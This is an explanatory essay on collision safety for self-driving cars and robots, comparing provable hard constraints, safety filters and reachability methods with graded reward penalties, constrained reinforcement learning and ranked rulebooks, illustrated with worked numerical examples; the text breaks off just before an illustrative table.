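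The safe distance depends heavily on the value assumed for *B*. A higher value covers more of the cars that might brake unusually hard, but lengthens the gap. If *B* is infinite, the safe distance in the example grows from 23 to 35 metres, as though the front car were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that regulators should set such values. That would make the level of caution public, but regulators would have to decide which braking is too unusual to plan for.

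The emphasis on fault matters most for bystanders who behave badly. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes planners that predict where others could go but leave out behaviour for which the other person would be solely to blame. It argues that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is "neither meaningful nor possible". That is convincing for a driver who might cross a solid line at speed. But a six-year-old who runs into the road may also be breaking a traffic rule, and a planner that leaves out this possibility can drive past a playground too fast to stop. RSS would still require the car to brake once the child appeared, which might be too late. A designer who wants to put bystanders first should therefore base predictions on what people actually do, regardless of fault.

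Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that road testing can't replace a proof. They put deaths from human driving at one per million hours and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A car that killed someone once in a million hours on average would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing a million test hours without a death.

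### Filters that correct the planner

Engineers often put the hard constraint in a separate filter, which receives the planner's command and changes it only if necessary. *SAFER* (2022) describes one for a mobile robot. If the robot would hit something within a short time on its current course, the filter brakes as hard as it can. If the collision would come a little later, a learned controller corrects the course. Otherwise the filter passes the command through unchanged.

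A barrier function makes the correction gradual. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define it as a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or negative when the machine is safe. The filter limits how quickly *h* may rise:

d*h*/d*t* ≤ −*α*(*h*)

where *α* is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. Far from danger, *h* may rise quickly. At the boundary it may not rise at all, so a machine that starts safe stays safe.

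Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still. If *d* is the distance between them, the designer can set *h* = 1 − *d* and *α*(*h*) = 0.5*h*. The robot may then approach at up to 2 m/s from 5 metres away, 1 m/s from 3 metres and 0.1 m/s from 1.2 metres. If the planner outputs 1.5 m/s at 3 metres, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s, the nearest permitted speed. It leaves 0.6 m/s unchanged. This version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so a filter for a real robot would also have to account for braking distance.

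Finding a suitable *h* for a skidding car is much harder, because the car may be clear of an obstacle but already out of control. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles this by modelling a game in which the controller steers and brakes to stay safe against the worst possible disturbances from the road. Each state gets a value, which is the worst danger level the car will reach if the controller acts as well as possible. A positive value means trouble is unavoidable within the period considered.

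The standard method calculates this value at every point on a grid. For six quantities with 100 grid values each, the grid has a trillion points. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, estimated the values with a neural network instead. Five professional drivers made more than 300 emergency manoeuvres around a stationary obstacle, producing about 4.4 million training samples.

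They then trained a steering controller on a simulated slippery road with an obstacle 40 metres along it. Training gave the controller a safety penalty whenever the estimated value was positive, and increased the weight of that penalty while its expected total was above a set limit. The table compares their method with two simpler versions over ten random seeds.

| Version | Avoided the obstacle | Also reached the target beyond it |
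|---|---|---|
| Reachability values, with a more responsive method of setting the price | 100% | 100% |
| Current danger only, with the same pricing method | 100% | 70% |
| Reachability values, with a simpler pricing method | 100% | 90% |

To reach the target, the car had to stay on the road and not turn too far from its heading. On a real street, a car that leaves the road to avoid an obstacle could drive onto a pavement and endanger people. Looking ahead helped with this, although ten seeds are too few to distinguish 90% from 100% with confidence.

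Jiang and colleagues also tested the controller against a conventional planner in a production car at about 54 km/h on a similarly slippery surface, where stopping would have taken at least 38 metres. Both avoided the obstacle, but the new controller cut the car's peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s and its peak turning rate from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second.

These are good results for emergency steering, but they don't show that a hard constraint works. The reachability values shaped the controller's training but didn't block unsafe commands afterwards. Jiang and colleagues chose an explicit limit because penalties in a reward function can't guarantee safety, but their limit applies to expected cost, so individual drives can exceed it. The obstacle was stationary, and they leave moving ones to future work.

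### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

A no-collision proof is about a model of the world, and it applies to a machine only if the machine fits that model. The robot in the earlier example keeps 2 metres away from people because it expects them to move at no more than 1.5 m/s. If a child 2 metres straight ahead runs at it at 3 m/s, the guarantee fails and they collide, but the precautions will have removed most of the robot's speed, leaving it moving at about 0.2 m/s.

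A perception failure can be much worse. If the sensors miss the child, the planner never calculates where the child could go, and the robot may hit the child at full speed while its software reports a clear path.

Mitsch and colleagues extended their proofs to cover limited errors in measuring the robot's position and speed, mostly by requiring the robot to keep a larger distance. They also describe a monitor that compares each new measurement with what the model allows and triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping, if the two don't match. The monitor could detect that a child is moving faster or the brakes are weaker than expected, but not that a person is present if the sensors never register them.

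A designer can also make the machine more cautious when it can't see well. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts the RSS following distance to conditions. It assumes no more braking than the road surface allows, and adds a margin that grows with speed and poor visibility. But the margin disappears if the software wrongly rates a foggy road as perfectly clear.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect any object. If each misses a dangerous object about once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same object about once in a billion hours. They say about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate such a system, instead of the billion hours direct testing would need.

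Using several sensors gives less protection when they can all fail for the same reason. Three sensing systems on a delivery robot in Chicago all missed the same glass wall. Fog, darkness and unusual clothing can also affect several sensors at once. A designer therefore has to show that the sensors fail independently, which requires data from those rare conditions.

These objections are a reason not to call a machine "provably safe" without stating what the proof assumes. They don't favour penalties over hard constraints, because a penalty for hitting a child also has no effect if the machine doesn't detect the child.

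### How "never" becomes a number

Because almost every movement in real traffic carries some risk, most systems need a limit on acceptable risk. For example, Mitsch and colleagues suggest that a designer who knows how obstacle speeds vary can set the assumed top speed two standard deviations above the average. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, about one obstacle in 44 will be faster, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

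Kushwaha and Biron distinguish three kinds of safety requirement. A hard requirement must hold at every moment. A chance constraint requires the machine to stay safe throughout with at least a certain probability. An expected-cost constraint limits only the average cost, so a system can satisfy it even if some drives are unsafe.

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) describes a method that first checks whether two cars are safe whatever happens. If they aren't, it estimates the probability of a collision and marks the encounter as risky if that probability is above 5%. That threshold may be sensible for issuing a warning, but it would be much too high for deciding whether a car is allowed to drive.

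Even a tiny collision risk allowed at each decision adds up. A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the chance of at least one in an hour would be about 3.5%. To keep the hourly risk to one in a billion, the limit for each decision would have to be about three in 100 trillion, which nobody could check by experiment.

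The usual defence of allowing a small chance of collision in a plan is that machines rarely carry out the whole plan. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) uses chance constraints and points to earlier work that relies on frequent replanning. A plan may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a cyclist three seconds from now, but the car will have detected what the cyclist does and changed the plan long before then. This makes the real risk lower than the calculated risk, as long as the car keeps enough room to change its plan.

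A probability limit is still a hard constraint, because the planner can't exceed it to save time. But the limit alone gives the planner no reason to reduce risks that are already below it. If the limit is one in 10,000, a planner will accept a risk of one in 11,000 to arrive a second earlier, even if slowing down would remove the risk altogether. The same limit also applies to gentle bumps and fatal impacts unless the designer sets a separate one for each. A careful designer would therefore combine the limit with a penalty for any remaining risk.

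### Robots that freeze in crowds

Allowing for more of the ways people might move leaves the robot fewer safe moves. Under the passive-safety formula, the robot in the worked example is not allowed to start moving if someone is within 33 centimetres. In a crowd leaving a train, someone is nearly always that close, so the robot can rarely start. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

In one configuration analysed by Mitsch and colleagues, a robot passing through a doorway with 25 centimetres to spare can move at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 m/s if obstacles might move at 1 m/s. In another, with faster obstacles and slower reactions, its permitted speed is zero. No-collision rules can also hinder road and air traffic. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to urban air traffic, notes that RSS assures safety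 but guarantees nothing about traffic flow.

The guarantee requires some of this caution. *ScenePilot* (2026) traces the caution in RSS mainly to the reaction time, during which the rear car might still be accelerating, and to pessimistic assumptions about braking. Faster reactions and better brakes reduce the required distance without weakening the guarantee. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot can obey passive safety and still cross an intersection, provided that the obstacle keeps moving and doesn't block the way forever. A dense crowd may not meet these conditions.

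In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that avoiding every possible inevitable collision state made robots stop and wait too often. They instead accept a certain probability of collision and allow for people who react to the robot. In *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) use graded penalties. Their robot looks for gaps between pedestrians, compares possible paths through them, and chooses the one that disturbs people least, based on how far individuals would have to step aside and how much the robot would disrupt the general flow.

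A robot that relies on people to step aside shifts part of the work of avoiding a collision to bystanders. Expecting some cooperation is reasonable, because people usually make way for one another, but a blind person or a toddler may not step aside. A robot that freezes can also cause harm by blocking a wheelchair or an exit.

The designer of a slow, light robot could also keep a hard constraint by permitting contact but limiting its force, as the standards for robot arms do. The robot could then creep forward at a speed that can't hurt anyone or knock them over. That wouldn't work for a two-tonne car, which should wait.

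### When no action passes

Suppose someone 2 metres away starts walking at 1 m/s towards the robot from the earlier example, which must stay 1 metre from people. At that distance the barrier condition lets the gap shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, no command meets the condition. Because the rule forbids both standing still and moving forward, it can't be used to choose between them.

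The filter still has to output something, so engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the machine miss a condition by an amount *δ* at a price. Kushwaha and Biron give a typical version, in which the filter minimises

(*u* − *u*₀)² + *pδ*²

where *u*₀ is the command the planner asked for, *u* is the command the filter sends, and *p* sets the price. In their formula, the slack applies to a condition that draws the machine towards its goal. This does no harm to the safety rule, because the goal gives way when the two conflict.

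Adding slack to the safety condition itself turns the hard constraint into a penalty. Suppose the planner wants to move forward at 1 m/s while a person is approaching and a wall is behind the robot. With a penalty weight of *p* = 1, the filter sends the robot towards the person at 0.25 m/s. The robot stands still only if *p* is at least 2.

The slack can weaken the rule even when the robot could obey it. In the earlier case, with a stationary person 3 metres away, the planned speed was 1.5 m/s and the filter allowed 1 m/s. With slack and *p* = 10, the filter would allow 1.05 m/s, because the penalty depends on the square of the violation and is therefore almost zero for a small one. The rule would look the same in the code, but the robot would now break it whenever the planned speed exceeded the limit.

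Defenders of hard constraints reply that a well-designed machine shouldn't reach this point. If it accepts only movements from which it can still stop safely, it will have no safe movement left only when an assumption has failed, for example because someone moved faster than expected. It can then brake, as Mitsch and colleagues' robot may do at any time. Braking usually makes a collision less harmful, but it isn't always the best choice, for example when a car on ice could still steer round someone.

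Engineers who need slack can ensure that the filter uses it only when it cannot satisfy the rules otherwise. One way is to make the penalty proportional to *δ* and high enough. Another is to have the filter first find the smallest possible violation and only then take the planner's command into account, which amounts to ranking the rules.

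## How do graded penalties work, and how large must they be?

A designer who uses a graded penalty has to choose its size, which determines how many completed trips outweigh a crash. If reaching the destination earns 1 point and a collision subtracts 20, the machine should accept one extra collision in return for 21 more completed trips to maximize its score, even if the designer never considered that trade-off.

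### The price of a crash in a 2026 reward

Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with a reward of this kind. A collision subtracts 3.5 points, each time step off the road subtracts 0.75, and reaching the goal adds 0.5. One crash therefore cancels the reward for seven completed trips. If a trip is worth $15 to the people involved, the crash penalty is equivalent to $105, less than the price of a new bumper. The penalty doesn't depend on speed or on whether the car hits another vehicle or some other object.

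Knox and colleagues test such numbers by calculating an indifference point, the collision rate at which a reward function values driving and staying parked equally. They compare three drives, in which the car stays parked, reaches its destination, or crashes halfway there. If *G* is the total score of a drive and *q* is the share of drives that succeed, driving and parking tie when

*G*(parked) = *q* × *G*(success) + (1 − *q*) × *G*(crash)

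If parking scores zero and we ignore the simulator's other reward terms, driving scores the same as parking under Hu and colleagues' reward when 0.5*q* − 3.5(1 − *q*) = 0, where *q* is the share of drives that succeed. This gives *q* = 0.875, or seven successful drives for each crash. Since the crashed car covers half its route, that is one crash per 7.5 route lengths, or one every 75 kilometres on a 10-kilometre commute. A car that crashes less often than this scores more by driving than by staying parked.

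Hu and colleagues report that the car they trained on this reward avoided at-fault collisions in 99.8% of ordinary test scenes and 96.7% of harder ones, so the reward doesn't imply a crash every 75 kilometres. Avoiding a crash usually means giving up very little reward, so even a small penalty makes it worthwhile. The size of the penalty matters when the car must give up a lot to stay safe, for example when the only safe choice is to abandon the trip.

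By the same calculation, a designer who wants at least *N* route lengths per crash must set the penalty at *N* − 0.5 times the goal reward. For a million kilometres per crash on 10-kilometre routes, *N* is 100,000 and the penalty is about 50,000 points, some 14,000 times the one Hu and colleagues used.

The off-road penalty creates a second problem because it accumulates. A car loses 4.5 points for six time steps off the road, or 4 if it still reaches its goal. It loses 3.5 for a collision, and no more after that because the simulator removes it. A car that has to choose between hitting something and spending six steps on the verge therefore scores better by hitting it. That may be the right choice if the verge is a crowded pavement, but it is clearly wrong if the verge is grass and the obstacle is a cyclist.

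### Worse than a drunk teenager

In 2021, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on cars that learn to drive and could calculate the scores needed for their tests in nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate the researchers estimated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. One of the other eight came from a racing video game, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standards of a public road.

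These results are old, but the 2026 reward passes only the first test. It scores a crash below parking, but still allows far more crashes than any licensing authority would.

The penalties were low partly because of how researchers chose them. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. An untrained car crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty can teach it to stay still, whereas a lower one gets it moving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but they suggest starting with a car that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

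*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in a driving simulator, including a reward function that deducts 1 point for a collision and gives nothing for anything else. In tests, the car trained on it averaged 0.45 km/h, covered about 1.5 metres per drive and never reached a destination. A penalty is large or small only relative to the rest of the reward function. Here driving earns nothing, so parking is the best choice whether a collision deducts 1 point or a million.

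### Paying for the bodywork twice

A single penalty for all collisions also doesn't reflect what each one damages. Suppose a designer deducts 50 points for any collision, to cover injuries, damaged property and dents in the car, and then 1 more point for every $100 of repairs to the car. The car can either clip a cyclist, which would leave the car unmarked, or hit a bollard, after which the car would need $3,000 of repairs. Clipping the cyclist loses 50 points and hitting the bollard loses 80, so the car clips the cyclist. The designer has penalized damage to the car twice and set the same 50-point deduction for injuring a cyclist as for scratching a post.

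Knox and colleagues propose separating the penalties so that repairs count only in the repair term, which stays because it also discourages driving that wears out the car. If the penalties are 5,000 points for injuring a cyclist, 5 for damaging a bollard and the same 30 for repairs, the car hits the bollard rather than the cyclist, for a total penalty of 35.

Separating the penalties also lets anyone check whether people rank above the machine. If writing off an $80,000 car adds 800 points, the penalty for a certain injury must exceed 800. It must be much larger when the injury is only a risk. If swerving would certainly write off the car and braking would leave a 1% chance of injuring someone, the injury penalty must exceed 80,000 points before the car swerves. No finite penalty puts people first at every level of risk, and a designer may not want that anyway, since few people would wreck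 a car to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a bruise.

Reward terms unrelated to collisions can also weaken a bystander's protection. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues recommend scoring the outcomes of a drive and letting the car learn how to achieve good ones. If designers add hints to speed up learning, they should keep them separate from the true reward.

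The review also proposes expressing everything in money, so that nobody has to invent weights for unlike things. Governments already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million for each death prevented. A penalty in dollars is much easier to criticise than a penalty of 3.5 points, and comparison with the department's figure would have exposed flaws in most of the rewards in the review.

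But the proposal adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected, so it doesn't put bystanders first. If passengers value their time at 30 cents a minute, saving one minute for each of 39 million passengers is worth slightly more than a pedestrian's life. People who accept such calculations for road building may still object to programming a car to follow them.

### Learning from crashes that almost never happen

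Even a penalty of the right size may be almost impossible to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain why with the example of a car learning to overtake. An attempt without a crash scores between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly the car overtakes and whether it succeeds. A crash scores −*r* and happens with probability *p*, so crashes contribute −*pr* to the average score.

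Suppose a bolder style of overtaking adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. With a penalty of 1,000, this risk lowers the average score by only a thousandth of a point. If the bolder style gains a hundredth of a point by completing more manoeuvres, the car still scores higher by adopting it. With a penalty of a million, the risk lowers the average score by one point. The bolder style can gain at most 2 points, by turning every −1 into a 1, so only a penalty above 2 million rules out every such trade. In general, the penalty *r* must be far larger than 1/*p*.

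Such a penalty makes the score extremely erratic. The variance of a score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Crashes add *pr*² to the average of the square and about *p*²*r*² to the square of the average, which is a million times smaller when *p* is one in a million. The variance is therefore about *pr*². The table shows the effect at this crash risk.

| Penalty | Effect on the average score | Typical spread of scores (standard deviation) due to crashes | Attempts needed to measure the average to within about 0.1 |
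|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 1 | 100 to 200 |
| 1 million | −1 | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 10 million | −10 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

If the designer wants crashes to be ten times rarer, the penalty has to be ten times larger, and the variance also grows tenfold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind a crash probability of one in a billion, which is a thousand times lower than in the table's example, so the penalty and the variance would both be a thousand times larger.

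The car learns from this erratic score, repeating manoeuvres that scored well and avoiding those that scored badly. A crash happens once in a million attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first million include none. Until a crash happens, the penalty has no effect on what the car learns. When one does happen, its score outweighs those of all the other attempts, including many in which the car drove exactly the same way and did not crash.

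A standard remedy for erratic scores is to subtract a baseline, roughly the score the car would expect in that situation, and learn from the difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that estimating the baseline is just as hard because it has to come from the same data.

Their argument is strongest for a car that meets danger as rarely as real drivers do, but a simulator can produce danger on demand. Hu and colleagues train a second network to make scenes harder for the car at its current skill level by changing the speeds of other road users, when they appear, and how the car itself starts. After 2 million miles of simulated driving, the car reached a collision score that took 4 million miles with ordinary training. Their comparison of final safety scores is less convincing, because the figures listed for three simpler versions of the method match, to the last decimal, those listed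 for three unrelated systems from a public leaderboard.

Adding artificial dangers to training also changes the effective penalty for a crash. If the car can't see a danger coming, it learns to expect that danger as often as it occurred in training, which makes the car more cautious than the penalty alone would. That is probably good for bystanders, but the designer can no longer tell from the reward function how much crash risk the car will accept.

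### Taking safety out of the reward

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the system needs a different structure, because no numerical trick will solve the problem. They divide the system into two parts. The first learns to set what they call Desires, which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a decision for each nearby vehicle about whether to give way to it, go first or stay clear. The second, which involves no learning, turns the Desires into a cost function and looks for the path that minimizes it while meeting a set of hard constraints.

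For example, giving way to another car means arriving at least half a second after it at the point where the two paths cross. A path that gets there only 0.2 seconds after the other car receives a penalty of 0.3, which a smoother ride could outweigh. Nothing can outweigh the hard constraints. No path may leave the road or bring the car close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same moment. If the learned part selects a tight gap in front of a lorry, the planner still has to find a path that keeps clear of the lorry. With these constraints, the crash penalty no longer needs to dominate the reward, so the scores stay in a range the car can learn from.

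They also shorten the attempts the car learns from, because variance grows with the number of decisions in each attempt. Merging takes about 25 seconds, or 250 decisions at ten a second. They arrange the decisions in a tree, starting with whether to change lanes and ending with how to treat each vehicle. The car can then learn some of the lower-level decisions from attempts lasting two or three seconds.

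The researchers tested this in simulation on a double merge, where traffic enters from two sides and many cars must cross to the opposite side. They used proprietary software, called the result a demonstration, and reported no collision rates, so the result is evidence that the design can work, but not that it is safe.

The division is sensible, and the runtime filters that correct a planner's commands use the same idea, but the constraints have to be the right ones. In the demonstration, the planner looked one second ahead and relied on predictions of where other vehicles would go. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds to stop, so a path could be clear for the whole second and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the same three researchers proposed a year later, deals with this by requiring enough distance to stop.

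### Letting the training set the price

Constrained learning lets the designer choose a tolerable collision rate and leaves the training to find the price. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, compared several versions. The usual one maximises the reward minus *λ* times the collision cost, where *λ* is an adjustable multiplier. After each round of training, the multiplier changes according to

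new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (measured cost − limit)

but never falls below zero. The step size *η* determines how quickly it moves.

Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 drives, *η* is 100, and *λ* starts at zero. In the first round the car crashes on 5% of its drives, so *λ* rises to 4. In the second it crashes on 3%, and *λ* rises to 6. In the third it crashes on 0.4%, which is below the limit, so *λ* falls to 5.4. If the process settles, *λ* ends up at the penalty that keeps the car just within the limit.

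Like any expected-cost constraint, however, this one limits only the average, so a car can meet it and still be very dangerous in some situations. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 drives, and 1% of drives pass a school at closing time. A car that never crashes anywhere else can hit someone on one in ten of its drives past the school and still meet the limit.

A stricter version applies the limit separately to every starting situation where the car could meet it, which would catch the school run. Each situation needs its own multiplier, so a second neural network has to learn the multipliers, and Zhang and colleagues found that this network made training less stable. The table gives their results in a simulator with dense traffic, where a drive lasted up to 1,000 steps and a step counted as unsafe if the car hit something or left the road.

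| Method | Drives that reached the destination | Unsafe steps per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filter that corrects each command | 73% | 12.9 |
| Second driver that takes over when risk is high | 78% | 14.2 |
| One adjustable multiplier | 74% | 9.2 |
| A multiplier for each situation | 68% | 3.3 |
| Fixed penalty on predicted risk above a limit | 73% | 4.3 |

None of the methods came close to the goal of zero. These are 2022 results with small networks, and later systems may do better. The filter in the first row used a rough learned model of danger, so its poor result is weak evidence about filters based on a proof.

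Rare events also make the multiplier swing. Suppose the limit is one collision per million drives and the collision rate is checked after every 1,000 drives. Nearly every check finds no collisions, so the multiplier keeps drifting down. When a check finds a single collision, the rate for those 1,000 drives is a thousand times the limit, and the multiplier rises by as much as it had fallen over 999 checks. The penalty for a crash therefore depends on how recently the car had one. Zhang and colleagues saw similar swings in training even with much more frequent violations, and their results were sensitive to the step size.

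Kushwaha and Biron add that many machines must be safe both during and after learning, for instance because people are nearby. A penalty multiplier that starts at zero gives no protection at first. The car has to collide to learn how heavily to weigh collisions, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### When a finite penalty is as good as a rule

Under certain conditions, a penalty leads to exactly the same behaviour as a hard constraint. Zhang and colleagues state the exact-penalty theorem by comparing two problems. The first is to minimise a cost *f*(*x*), such as delay, while keeping every *gᵢ*(*x*) at or below zero, where each *gᵢ* measures how far the machine is over some limit. The second has no constraints and minimises

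*f*(*x*) + *κ* × Σ max(0, *gᵢ*(*x*))

so that the machine pays *κ* for each unit by which it exceeds a limit. In their statement, the two problems have the same solutions if *κ* is at least as large as the largest multiplier in the solution to the first.

Suppose a car passing a parked van gains 2 points for each extra km/h, and the safe limit is 20 km/h. The multiplier, which is the number of points gained by raising the limit by 1 km/h, is then 2. If the penalty is 1 point per km/h over the limit, the car still gains a net point for each extra km/h and goes as fast as it can. If the penalty is 3 points, the car loses a net point for each km/h over the limit and drives at exactly 20 km/h, as it would under a hard constraint. If the penalty is exactly 2 points, 20 km/h and all higher speeds score the same, so a careful designer sets the penalty above 2.

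As with slack in a safety filter, the penalty must also rise in proportion to the excess and not to its square.

The theorem shows that penalties are not always weaker than rules, but it is less useful for a car that learns, because the designer can rarely check its conditions. The threshold for *κ* depends on the largest multiplier, which comes from solving the constrained problem, and nobody can solve that problem exactly for a neural network in traffic. A suitable multiplier may not exist if the car sometimes cannot stay within the limit, as when a child steps out too close to avoid. The theorem also concerns the best possible solutions, and training may stop at a network that is not one of them.

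The constraint is also learned. In Zhang and colleagues' system, *g* depends on a neural network's estimate of future collisions, so a large enough *κ* can at best keep that estimate within the limit.

Zhang and colleagues therefore chose *κ* by experiment. They used 5 and recommended trying larger values. When *κ* was too small, the number of unsafe steps sometimes did not settle at a low level. Once *κ* was large enough, increasing it further made almost no difference, as the theorem would suggest. The car still averaged 4.3 unsafe steps per drive.

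The theorem also doesn't make a constraint stricter. If the original constraint limits average collisions, a large enough penalty reproduces that limit, including its weakness on the school run. For a penalty on rare collisions, the threshold can be finite but still enormous, which makes the scores erratic again.

### Raising the penalty fifty times

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, November 2026) directly tested whether larger penalties produce more caution. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target beyond two pillars without touching them. The arm couldn't sense the pillars, but it could learn where they were because they stood in roughly the same places every time, drifting by up to 15 millimetres. It lost 0.2 points for each time step it touched a pillar, and 0.05 points for every time step to encourage short paths. The arm could pass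 through the pillars, so a collision didn't stop it.

Hao trained the arm with pillars 30 millimetres in radius and then tested it with pillars of up to 55 millimetres. Some versions had a collision penalty 25 or 50 times larger than the original. Another kept the original but added a second penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar.

| Reward used in training | Smallest gap left around the pillars | Reached the target without a collision, 30 mm pillars | Same, 55 mm pillars |
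|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 (25 times larger) | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 (50 times larger) | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 plus a penalty for closeness | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the penalty 25 times as large did not change the gap, and making it 50 times as large helped somewhat, but unreliably. With the largest pillars, only two of the ten arms trained with the 50-fold penalty succeeded at least half the time, compared with all 30 arms trained with the closeness penalty.

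A collision penalty is zero whether a path misses the pillar by 1 millimetre or by 50, so making the penalty 50 times larger doesn't change the score of either path. Since the arm loses points for taking longer, it learns to cut the corner as closely as it can. The pillars' drift made very close paths slightly risky, which may be why the arm kept a few millimetres further away under the largest penalty.

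The penalty for closeness is *1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²* per step, where *d* is the gap in millimetres. This comes to about 1.15 points per step at 10 millimetres, 0.24 at 48 and nothing beyond 80, so the penalty pushes the arm to move away long before it touches anything. The wider route was about 19% longer, and the arm sometimes failed to reach targets at the far edge of its range. The arm had also learned to stay a fixed distance from each pillar's centre, so the extra width of larger pillars took up the gap.

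The result comes from one simulated task with no people in it, and Hao doesn't rule out that an even larger penalty would work. But a car would have the same incentive. If it loses points only for contact, and the cyclists in its training never wobble, it earns nothing extra by leaving them more than a few centimetres of room.

Penalising closeness seems to contradict Knox and colleagues' advice to score outcomes and leave out hints about how to drive. Both can be right if training includes the variety that the machine will meet later. An arm trained with pillars of many sizes, or a car trained with cyclists who sometimes swerve, would collide more often on close passes, so an ordinary collision penalty would favour a wider gap. Hao deliberately didn't vary the pillars' size in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether this would work as well as penalising closeness. A designer who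 can't be sure that training includes every kind of cyclist should probably penalise closeness too.

### Pedestrians with no price

In an experiment published in March 2026, Huang and colleagues instead removed the collision penalty. They retrained three driving agents in a simulated town with 20 vehicles, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. Hitting another vehicle still ended the drive, so the agent lost any reward it could have earned afterwards, which works like a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist carried no penalty and the drive continued, so the agents had no direct reason to avoid these vulnerable road users.

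The reward that Huang and colleagues used contains another source of caution, so they wanted to know whether their agent would learn to avoid people anyway. During training, an AI model compares an overhead view of the road with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. A detector also checks the camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals. If it finds any, a larger model describes the danger, for example as a pedestrian crossing ahead. The more closely the scene matches a description of danger, the lower the target speed in the reward. The finished agent drives without any of these models.

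On average, this agent hit vulnerable road users 476 times during training, compared with 556 and 608 times for the other two. Near the end of training, it still hit at least one on 27% of its drives, compared with 33% and 34% for the others. There is only weak evidence that it protects them best, as Huang and colleagues say, because they trained each agent only three times and the standard deviation for their own was 176 hits, more than twice its lead over the second-best. They also didn't report the same count for agents trained with a penalty, so their results don't show how many of the 476 hits a penalty would have prevented.

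The agent's clearer improvement was in its speed at impact, which averaged 0.7 km/h on test routes, compared with 3.9 and 4.6 km/h for the others, although these figures also come from three training runs each. This fits the reward, which scores how closely the agent matches the recommended speed, along with its lane position, heading and steadiness, and multiplies the scores so that a good one can't make up for a zero. None of the scores depends on whether the car touches anyone. Unless the recommended speed falls to zero, an agent that drives into a pedestrian at exactly that speed loses no points.

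## What should the machine do when it cannot keep every rule?

A child runs out from behind a parked van, and a self-driving car is too close to stop. It can brake in its lane and hit the child, steer into a bollard, or cross into the oncoming lane. Each option breaks a rule, so the software needs a way to decide which rule to break. Designers can rank the rules and protect the higher ones first, or they can give every kind of harm a number and have the car choose the option with the lowest total.

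### Rules in order of rank

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy ranked the rules in its cars. A rulebook is a set of rules, some of which rank above others. Each rule is a formula that takes a complete outcome, meaning how the car and everyone around it move, and scores how badly that outcome breaks the rule. A score of zero means the outcome keeps the rule.

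The number needs to show how badly the car breaks a rule, because the car may have to break it anyway. If a speed-limit rule returns 1 for any speeding, a car already over the limit gains nothing in its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues therefore measure how long the car speeds, or how long and by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. They treat no outcome as infeasible, so the planner can always choose one, even when every option is terrible.

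Suppose an empty robotaxi has four rules, in order of priority: do not hit people, do not hit objects, stay in lane, and make progress. When the child runs out, the planner finds four manoeuvres. The numbers are illustrative.

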